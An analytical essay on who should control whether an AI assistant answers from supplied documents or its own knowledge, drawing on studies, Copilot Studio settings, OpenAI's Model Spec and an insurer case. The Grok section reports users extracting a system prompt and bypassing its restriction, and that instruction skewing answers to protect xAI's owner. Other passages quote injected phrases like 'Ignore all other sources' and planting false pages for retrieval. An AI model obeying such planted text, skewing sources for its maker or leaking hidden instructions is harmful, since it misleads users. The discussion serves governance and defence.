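When nearly all uses are alike, a setting can improve only slightly on a single default, and only if people use it almost perfectly. A developer whose customers all work from well-kept documents should probably keep the default.

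A model that judges each case itself scores the share of these questions it judges correctly. With 30% of deployments unreliable, it must score above 69% to beat the default and above 87% to beat a setting that is always chosen correctly. If the setting is chosen correctly 90% of the time, the second threshold falls to about 80%. A setting can't exceed 87% here because, unlike a model that judges each case, it applies one rule to all of a product's questions, including those where a generally good handbook is wrong. Published scores don't show directly whether current models reach these thresholds, since tests such as Huang and colleagues' include questions on which both sources are wrong.

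### One passage, two tasks

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that no single rule suits every task. They took questions from existing datasets, each with at least two acceptable answers, and identified which answer each model gave from its own knowledge. They then gave the model a passage supporting a different answer.

One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The answer from the model's own knowledge is fishing, but the passage says that many residents work in fields such as IT and medicine. The correct answer is IT and medicine if the model is instructed to use only the passage, and fishing if it is instructed to ignore all supplied text. A model that always relies on the same source can answer correctly under only one of these instructions.

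Adding an explanation to the passage makes models more likely to follow it. The table shows the five open models' accuracy with and without an explanation when the passage plausibly contradicted the model's belief.

| Model | Passage only, no explanation | Passage only, explanation | Own knowledge, no explanation | Own knowledge, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 42.2% | 18.4% | 6.4% |
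| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% | 85.5% | 25.7% | 4.1% |

The explanations helped four of the five models when the task required the passage, and hurt all five when it required the model's own knowledge. The model they did not help on the passage task, OLMo2-7B, had only 177 test questions, while most of the others had thousands. Training a model to rely more on context might produce a similar trade-off, though an explanation in the prompt is not the same as training.

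The trade-off isn't fixed, however. When Sun and colleagues repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the explained version, models improved on the passage-only task and lost less on the own-knowledge task. A model can also score low on both tasks. Mistral-7B answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly under either instruction. Much of its problem was therefore in following the instruction or reading the passage, and changing the default would not fix that.

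These tasks are somewhat artificial, since few people supply a passage and then ask the model to ignore it. The study shows that a single rule must fail on some tasks, but it doesn't measure how often real users need each source. The invented 70% and 30% stand for that frequency, and the case for a setting depends heavily on it.

### One model or two

A setting normally requires one model to be good at both using supplied text and answering from memory. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether training one model for both makes it worse at either. They fine-tuned two versions of each base model on about 29,000 requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning), adding relevant passages to the examples for one version but not the other.

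Across 11 question sets with passages supplied, the version trained with passages scored higher on average than the version trained without them for all three base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 61.5% versus 57.7%. The gap was larger (72.3% versus 60.7%) on a set where the passage contradicted common knowledge. When no passages were supplied, the version trained without them did better.

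When trained on false data, the version trained without passages also memorised more of the false facts and forgot more of its original knowledge than the version trained with passages. This is probably because the passages supplied the false answers, so the version trained with them had less need to memorise those answers.

Lee and colleagues then compared two ways of getting both abilities. In the first, they trained a single model on a mixture of examples with and without passages, and an even split gave the best balance. In the second, they kept two models, one trained with passages and one without, and sent each question to the model that matched whether a passage was present. Averaged over nine question sets, with and without passages, the two-model system scored 56.7% and the mixed model 55.6%. When they trained only small additions to a shared model, which takes fewer resources, the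 two-model system scored 54.5% and the mixed model 53.0%.

In this study, combining both behaviours in one model lowered performance by only 1 to 1.5 points. Some of that drop may come from less training on each behaviour. The researchers kept the total number of examples fixed when they varied the mixture, so a half-and-half model was trained on half as many examples of each kind as the specialised models.

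The comparison also doesn't test a source setting, because the system chose a model by checking whether a passage was present, regardless of which source the user wanted. If a passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the system would always use the model trained to rely on text. The researchers assumed that passages were reliable, and they excluded the two hardest tests of using supplied text from the average, including the one with contradictory passages.

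An operator could let a setting choose between the models instead. But the model trained without passages can still be influenced by one. The Llama version gave the contradictory passage's answer 60.7% of the time, so the software would also have to remove the passage. Removing it guarantees that it can't influence the answer, which no instruction can do. But the model then has no text to fall back on when it is unsure, so this setting can't provide a true memory-first rule.

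An older paper, *Dancing in Chains* (2024), reports a much larger loss in a related case. Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop. A source setting is itself an instruction, so a model trained heavily to use supplied text might become worse at obeying a request not to use it. Minder and colleagues avoided this by training on equal numbers of examples of each instruction.

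### Defaults change during training

Later training can change a model's default. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested models during instruction tuning with passages that contradicted well-known facts. Llama2-7B gave the passage's answer about 30% of the time at first, rose to about 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. Its average score on standard benchmarks kept rising after the drop began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it.

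The cause appears to be training examples in which the text repeats something the model already knows. Suppose the text says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument Emmy played. The model needs the text to answer, but it could answer the same question about Einstein from memory. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. Once it does well on those, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can improve on them by relying on what it knows.

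Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model and tested the explanation on Llama. Training only on examples that included some text didn't prevent the drop in context reliance. When they removed the quarter of those examples that the model could best predict without the text, it barely fell, but benchmark scores were lower than with the full training set.

Adding counterfactual passages, as KAFT does, helped only partly. When the researchers added counterfactual examples equal to 10% of one training set, the model followed altered biographies more often but was no better at giving a famous quotation a different ending. Its score on ordinary reading questions fell from 76% to 62%. Instructing the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the drop, so changing the default can also weaken a setting that relies on an instruction.

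Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related loss even when the supplied text did not conflict with the model's own knowledge. After instruction tuning, most of the open models they tested became worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The models improved again when the researchers removed the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's, so they had not lost the ability. As a remedy, the researchers added a special marker during fine-tuning to requests whose answers drew heavily on the user's text. The marker then worked as a kind of setting, which a user could add to a request to ask for closer attention to the supplied text.

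The marker raised one Llama-2-7B model's score on the hidden-sentence test from 34% to 70%. When the marker was also on for general requests, the same model's quality rating fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Ratings rose in six of the nine combinations of model and training data and fell in three. Leaving such a setting on all the time can therefore raise or lower quality, so an operator would need to test it with the particular model.

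Whether a model favours supplied text by default can also depend on how the text is written. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using false claims such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The models saw each claim either as one sentence or as a longer passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often each model adopted the false claim.

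| Model family | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Longer passage, base | Longer passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models were much more likely to reject a bare claim, but a longer passage still changed their answers almost every time, so neither "context-first" nor "memory-first" describes them well. A one-line notice that a shop has cut its refund period to 14 days might not change such a model's answer, while a well-written false article would.

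Pandere and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts that make up a model's attention components. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning, but their influence had changed. This helps explain how later training can change a default without removing the ability to follow text.

The result doesn't extend to every model. The models here had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and their task was to complete a sentence, without the markers that chat products use. The much larger commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's tests nearly always followed a single false sentence.

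Training can also move a default in the other direction. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that when the training context contains useful information, a model can reduce its errors by using that information directly instead of storing it in its weights. The model then does well with helpful context but worse when context is missing or misleading. The direction therefore depends on the training data, and a developer who promises a particular default has to test it again after each round of training. This weakens the claim that a default needs testing only once, although a setting needs the same repeated tests for every option.

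### Requests that need both sources

Some requests need both the supplied text and the model's own knowledge. If an editor asks what a draft gets wrong about France, a good reply says that the draft names London as the capital and that the capital is Paris. Neither source is enough alone, so switching between relying on one and relying on the other doesn't help.

Some mixed requests are easier. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the 3% late fee in a draft contract is unusually high. A context-first model can take the fee from the draft and fall back on its own knowledge for the usual range, because the two sources answer different parts of the question. The difficulty comes when both sources answer the same part and the person needs both answers.

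Sun and colleagues included a task of this kind. They gave models a passage that plausibly contradicted their beliefs, told them to combine it with their own knowledge, and counted an answer as fully correct only if it selected both views. The five open models did this 0% to 2.1% of the time. When the passage agreed with the model, so that only one answer was needed, they were right 44% to 84% of the time.

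The wording of the task probably explains some of the failures. The prompt included a warning that the source wasn't always reliable, and a question about "the most common occupation" seems to call for one answer, so a sensible person might have chosen one too. But models also did poorly with clearer instructions. In another task, the researchers supplied one passage for each answer and asked for a response that covered both, even if they contradicted each other. When both passages were plausible, four of the open models selected exactly the two right answers at most 1.3% of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7%, which is lower than the score of about 67% it would have received for naming just one of the two right answers every time.

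The editor could instead write an instruction for how to use each source, such as "List what the draft claims, then check each claim against your own knowledge." This is more specific than a switch between two sources, and Minder and colleagues' training pairs don't cover it because each example has one answer from one source. Training a model to follow it would require target answers that include the draft's claim, the model's own answer and any disagreement between them.

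## Who should hold the control

Microsoft's tools for building assistants let the operator control which sources the model may use. Businesses use one of these tools, Copilot Studio, to build "agents" that answer questions from their own documents. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* explains that an option called General Knowledge, or "Allow ungrounded responses", lets an agent attempt questions even when nobody has supplied the information. Microsoft advises builders to switch it off if they want answers only from material they supplied.

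### The options and their defaults

Microsoft explains in a support article that an agent with General Knowledge on uses both the documents and the model's own knowledge, turning to the latter when it finds no answer in the documents. This is close to the context-first rule, but the article doesn't specify which source the agent follows when the two disagree. Microsoft also says the agent may answer questions unrelated to its subject.

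An operator who wants an agent to answer only from the business's documents has to switch off both this option and a separate one that lets the agent search every public website that Bing indexes.

Microsoft offers a similar control for declarative agents, which a business sets up with a file that specifies the model's instructions, knowledge and actions. The control lets builders "discourage" answers from the model's internal knowledge but not forbid them, according to the announcement reproduced in Ferreira's *New declarative agent control to prioritize agent knowledge sources*. It is off by default, so the model can presumably use its own knowledge unless a builder turns the control on. The General Knowledge setting also seems to allow this by default, because Microsoft's training exercise *Generative Answers* has builders start by switching it off.

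According to Microsoft's instructions, these options are in the builder's settings. Microsoft advises builders to tell users to treat answers with caution and verify them when appropriate, but the instructions don't mention showing users which options are on. A builder can mark a document as an "official source" if it goes through strict verification, so that people can rely on it without checking. But the mark concerns the document's quality and doesn't show whether the agent has added something from the model's own knowledge.

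### When the switch is off and the sources still mix

Switching General Knowledge off doesn't always work. In an undated support article, Microsoft describes a customer whose agent still seemed to mix in what the model had learned, even with the setting off and a source specified. The article suggests that the setting "may not be functioning as intended". It advises the customer to confirm that the option is off, review the logs, look for recent changes to the documents and watch for topics that trigger the problem. Apart from the first, these steps help a builder find the mixing but don't stop it.

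An operator can delete a document but can't remove a model's own knowledge with a switch, because the weights that hold that knowledge also produce the model's sentences. Software can instead send the model an instruction, refuse to answer when a search finds nothing, or check a finished answer against the documents. A builder may not know which of these an option does. In *Prioritize the knowledge sources you added for agent knowledge-based queries*, a 2025 forum post named after a Copilot Studio option, a builder asks whether the option is just a text prompt that Microsoft adds behind the scenes.

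Written rules have failed too. In January 2025, a customer asked Microsoft (2025) how to stop agents in SharePoint, its document-sharing product, from using general knowledge. The suggested solution was to add a rule to the agent's instructions: "Do not use general knowledge to respond to questions." Two customers replied that their agents still used general knowledge.

These are only a few complaints, and they don't show how often the options work. Canedo found that six commercial models, when told to use only the supplied facts, withheld many answers they could have given, so failures like these may depend on the product. But an operator would be unwise to rely on such an option without testing it.

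### What each party knows, and could gain by misuse

The operator has a good claim to choose for a whole product because it knows the documents. A hospital knows who reviewed its drug protocols and when, so it can judge how often the protocols are right when the model disagrees with them. Pham Van and Tran's calculation requires that figure, and neither the model nor most users can supply it. The operator is also responsible for the product, and customers can complain to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, also supports giving operators broad latitude, on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out to competitors.

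Competition is a weak safeguard here, because customers can only leave over a restriction they notice. They can tell when a chatbot refuses to discuss sport, but an answer that leaves out their legal rights looks complete. A shop could gain by making its assistant answer only from a returns policy that omits those rights. Its staff could see this restriction in the settings, and a consumer group could find it by asking questions with known answers. A customer would need a second source of information to detect it, and she may have come to the assistant because she didn't have one.

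The user has a claim to the control because only she knows whether she is checking a draft or looking for the truth, and she may want both within one conversation. She has little to gain by misleading herself, but she could mislead others by asking the model for a document's claims and presenting them as established fact. Recipients wouldn't see the setting and would have to check the facts themselves.

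Some users also have good reason to want a control they shouldn't have. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a maths tutor to give hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The approved reply keeps giving hints. A teacher who restricts a history assistant to the assigned reading could reasonably expect it to keep to that reading even if a student told it not to.

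The text's author may know the subject best. A manufacturer knows what dose of its drug it tested, and the text of a statute is the best evidence of the law. But a context-first rule gives authors control whether or not they know the subject. A seller could publish a page with false claims about a rival and wait for a search tool to retrieve it. The operator could detect this by reading what its product retrieves, though few operators could read every page that a web search might return. A user could detect it by opening the source, if the answer includes a link.

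The developer can measure how the model handles each kind of conflict and knows roughly when its training data ends. It can also set limits that protect people in every product built on the model, which no single operator can do. OpenAI commits to giving people who use its own consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A similar limit could stop an operator from using a "documents only" setting to withhold a warning about a dangerous overdose.

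A developer knows little about a particular firm's documents or a particular user's purpose, so it is poorly placed to choose a source for each question. It could also misuse the control more widely than anyone else, by protecting its reputation, business partners or owner in every product at once. Outsiders could look for such misuse by asking several companies' models the same questions, but they would have to know what to ask about.

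### The Grok case

In February 2025, users discovered that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had instructed its chatbot Grok in the system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction protected Musk, and because xAI was both the developer and the operator, no separate operator could have refused it.

The instruction came to light, according to eWeek, when someone on X asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on the social network was and told it to print all the instructions it was following. Grok included this one in its list. VentureBeat credits screenshots from a user who goes by Wyatt Walls, who also got Grok to briefly bypass the restriction and criticise both men.

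Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction existed. He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company (Fortune, 2025). He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

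If his account is right, one employee could change which sources a widely used chatbot relied on, and the company's own checks didn't stop it. Users caught the change partly because xAI let them inspect its system prompts. This would have been much harder if xAI had trained the preference into the weights or applied it through activation steering, since neither method puts an instruction in the prompt that the chatbot could print.

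The Grok instruction was also an unusual source setting because it selected sources by their conclusion, which came close to choosing the answer. An instruction such as "Use only the attached policy" selects a source before anyone knows what answer it contains. The Grok instruction fails one useful test of a source setting, which is whether the setting's author could have written it without knowing the sources' conclusions. A newspaper's rule to prefer court records over anonymous posts passes this test.

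A setting can pass this test and still be unfair. Five months after the February case, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction names a type of source rather than a particular conclusion, but it could still tilt Grok's answers, and users complained that it did. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* had already linked the February case to wider questions about whether Musk or people working for him adjusted Grok's answers for political reasons.

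### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's Model Spec mainly sets out whose instructions the model should follow, with higher levels of authority overriding lower ones. It has no general rule for choosing between a document and the model's memory. OpenAI calls operators "developers". The table's first two columns follow the October 2025 version, and the last is an inference about source settings.

| Level | Who or what is at this level | What it could mean for a source setting |
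|---|---|---|
| Root and system | OpenAI | OpenAI could forbid certain settings in every product |
| Developer | The operator | An insurer could limit its assistant to policy documents |
| User | The person using the product | A customer could choose a source if the insurer has left that open |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | The model could follow a usual order of sources until the conversation suggests another |
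| No authority | Quoted text, attached files and results from tools | A web page could not select itself by containing an instruction |

OpenAI's examples suggest that operators have fairly strong power over the assistant. In one, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for sports news, and the approved reply is that the assistant's expertise is in recipes and cooking. An operator could probably limit the assistant's sources in the same way. The user could then ask about a document's contents, but couldn't force the assistant to answer from its general knowledge.

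The lowest level protects against orders hidden in documents. If a retrieved page contains the sentence "Ignore all other sources", the model should treat this as information about the page and not obey it, unless someone with authority has told it to follow instructions from that page. An operator can delegate limited authority to a text. In one example, a shop lets a customer's saved preferences affect the assistant's style but not its decisions. The preferences ask for a closing thank-you and for free shipping, so the assistant adds the thank-you but does not grant the free shipping.

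This rule doesn't stop a document from supplying a false fact. "The capital of France is London" contains no instruction, so denying it authority doesn't settle whether the model should believe it. A person planting false text could make the claim without giving any orders. In OpenAI's closest example, the model has to classify a comment that advertises a digital coin and includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". The correct classification is spam, so the comment's claim about itself evidently shouldn't decide the matter, but the example doesn't provide a general rule for facts.

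OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". Under this order, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, operators direct their products within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that operators and users can change.

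The update adds guidance on context such as earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Suppose an editor has often asked for factual corrections but now writes, "Tell me only what this draft says." The model should report the draft's claim that London is the capital without correcting it, even if her earlier requests suggest she would want a correction.

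The model must also give full and accurate answers when users ask how it used context. It seems to follow that if a user asks whether an answer came from her document, the model shouldn't guess or give a convenient reply. This rule protects only users who think to ask, and the experiments by Afendulev and colleagues suggest that it is hard to follow, particularly when the document and the model's memory agree.

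OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment where their instructions run out. But the passages Mowshowitz quotes also warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. This appears to favour a model that follows a clear request about which source to use and mentions any serious conflict, rather than silently switching to the source it prefers.

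OpenAI says it has models follow an order of authority because the alternative would give OpenAI itself too much power. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good argument against developers choosing sources for everyone, but a weaker one against a model weighing facts, since a model can reject a document's false claim and still follow every instruction it has received.

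Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach may leave more to the model's judgment when an instruction about sources fits a situation badly. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported that month. Under that rule, an assistant limited to one document should presumably admit that it can't answer a question the document doesn't cover, even if the model's own knowledge contains the answer.

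Models don't always follow the published rules for their behaviour. In tests based on an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. The tests covered all the text-based parts of the Spec, so they don't show how often the models respect a restriction on sources.

### An insurer's assistant and an outdated policy

Dividing the control among the developer, the operator and the user could make use of what each of them knows. The developer would set limits for every product, the operator would choose a range of settings within those limits, and the user would choose a setting within that range. The product would show which setting was on. A hard case for this arrangement arises when an insurer's assistant may use only the customer's policy document and that document misstates current law.

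Suppose the policy requires customers to report a theft within 7 days, but a law passed after the insurer wrote it gives all customers 30 days, whatever their policies state. A customer whose bicycle was stolen 12 days ago asks, "Is it too late to claim?"

An assistant that follows only the policy would tell her it is too late. That answer is faithful to the document but wrong, and if she believes it, she loses the price of a bicycle. The insurer saves money, even if nobody there intended it. In Copilot Studio, the insurer might also have marked the policy as an official source, which would encourage her to trust the answer.

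The table shows what each layer could require here.

| Layer | Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's limit | Never present a policy's terms as the law; admit when a question goes beyond the document | The assistant can't simply answer "Yes, it's too late" |
| Operator's range | Policy only, or policy and the official text of the law | The insurer can keep the model's memory out of the answer |
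| User's choice | "What does my policy say?" or "What are my rights?" | The customer can ask the question that matters to her |
| Disclosure | "From your policy. Not checked against current law." | She can see what the assistant has left out |

With the narrower setting, a good answer would be that her policy sets a limit of 7 days, that the assistant can't check whether the law gives her longer, and that the insurance regulator could tell her. The assistant doesn't need to know about the new law to give this answer. It only has to recognise that "too late to claim" is partly a legal question, which a policy document can't settle.

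Letting the model use its own knowledge would be less reliable. A model trained after the law changed might have learned about the 30 days. One trained earlier would have learned the old law, under which the insurer's limit was valid, so it would repeat the insurer's mistake. A product that gave both answers would then show the customer the same wrong answer twice. The model might also draw on a similar law from another country. The operator's restriction therefore has a benefit, and the developer would be wrong to ban it.

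The wider setting works better if the insurer supplies the statute and ranks it above the policy. The model would then answer that the policy gives 7 days but the law gives 30, so she still has 18 days left. Li and colleagues' longer ranking of sources would allow this. But this approach depends on the insurer adding the new law and keeping it up to date, and an insurer that had done so would probably have corrected its policy too.

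It isn't clear that OpenAI's current rules would produce the careful answer. The operator has more authority than the customer, so its instruction to use only the policy would stand, and the assistant could decline to discuss the law. The Spec's honesty value requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about. This seems to rule out stating the policy's limit as the law if the model knows the law is different. If the model doesn't know, the duty to warn the customer is weaker. OpenAI's commitment on safety-critical information probably wouldn't help, since a bicycle claim isn't a safety matter.

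Another part of the October 2025 Spec offers a useful precedent. If local law forces OpenAI's model to omit something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model has to tell the user what type of information it left out and why, without revealing the information itself. Extending this rule to operators' restrictions on sources would cover the insurer's case, although operators might reasonably want to give a short explanation of their own.

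### Objections to dividing the control

An insurer might object that it restricted the assistant because any mention of the law exposes the company to liability. The careful answer avoids most of this risk because it makes no claim about what the law is. Telling a customer flatly that she has lost her claim seems riskier for the insurer than telling her that the assistant has only read the policy.

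People may also ignore notices. There is some evidence for this in Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used cars, where seeing two verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions. A line of small print under every answer would probably do little. Stating the limit in the answer itself ("Your policy gives you 7 days, but I can't check the law") is harder to miss, and the assistant could do this only for questions about rights, deadlines and safety. But it would then have to recognise those questions, which requires some of the model judgment that a restriction is meant to avoid.

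In some products, nobody reads the answer. OpenAI notes that a model answering through its programming interface can't tell whether a separate user exists. If the insurer's software automatically closes the claim when the answer is "too late", a warning in the text won't protect anyone. The software could instead store the setting and the document's date with each answer, so that a person reviewing the closed claim could see that the assistant never checked the law. These records would also help a regulator investigate whether the insurer gained from a restriction it should have changed.

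Operators may argue that letting users choose would undermine products that work only because of a restriction. This is true of the maths tutor, and the operator should be able to leave the user no choice there. The insurer's case is different because the customer is deciding about her own money and the insurer benefits if she gets it wrong. Where the operator and the user have opposing interests, a developer could require the operator to offer some choice, or at least to refer the user elsewhere. The developer would need to define those cases in advance, and people will disagree about which cases qualify.

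A more serious objection is that the developer's limits are also a form of control, and the developer has the widest reach. The Grok instruction came from the top layer, so neither an operator's range nor a user's choice could have corrected it. Publishing the limits would help, as would banning limits that select sources by their conclusions. After another unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub. But a published prompt doesn't reveal what a company has trained into the weights, so outside researchers would still need to test the model with matched questions, such as the same accusation against the developer's owner and against a rival, with equally good sources for each.

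Keeping a setting secret would hide it mainly from ordinary users, who need to know it. Disclosing that a product puts web pages first could also help attackers, who would then know that planting false text may work, but they can find this out anyway by writing a page and asking the product a few questions about it. Ordinary users are unlikely to run such a test.

Finally, every layer adds settings to test, and the operator would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed. A small business might do better to offer two options, the document alone or the document with a named official source, and test both properly. If nearly all its users need the same source, it could offer only one setting, but it should still tell them which source it uses.
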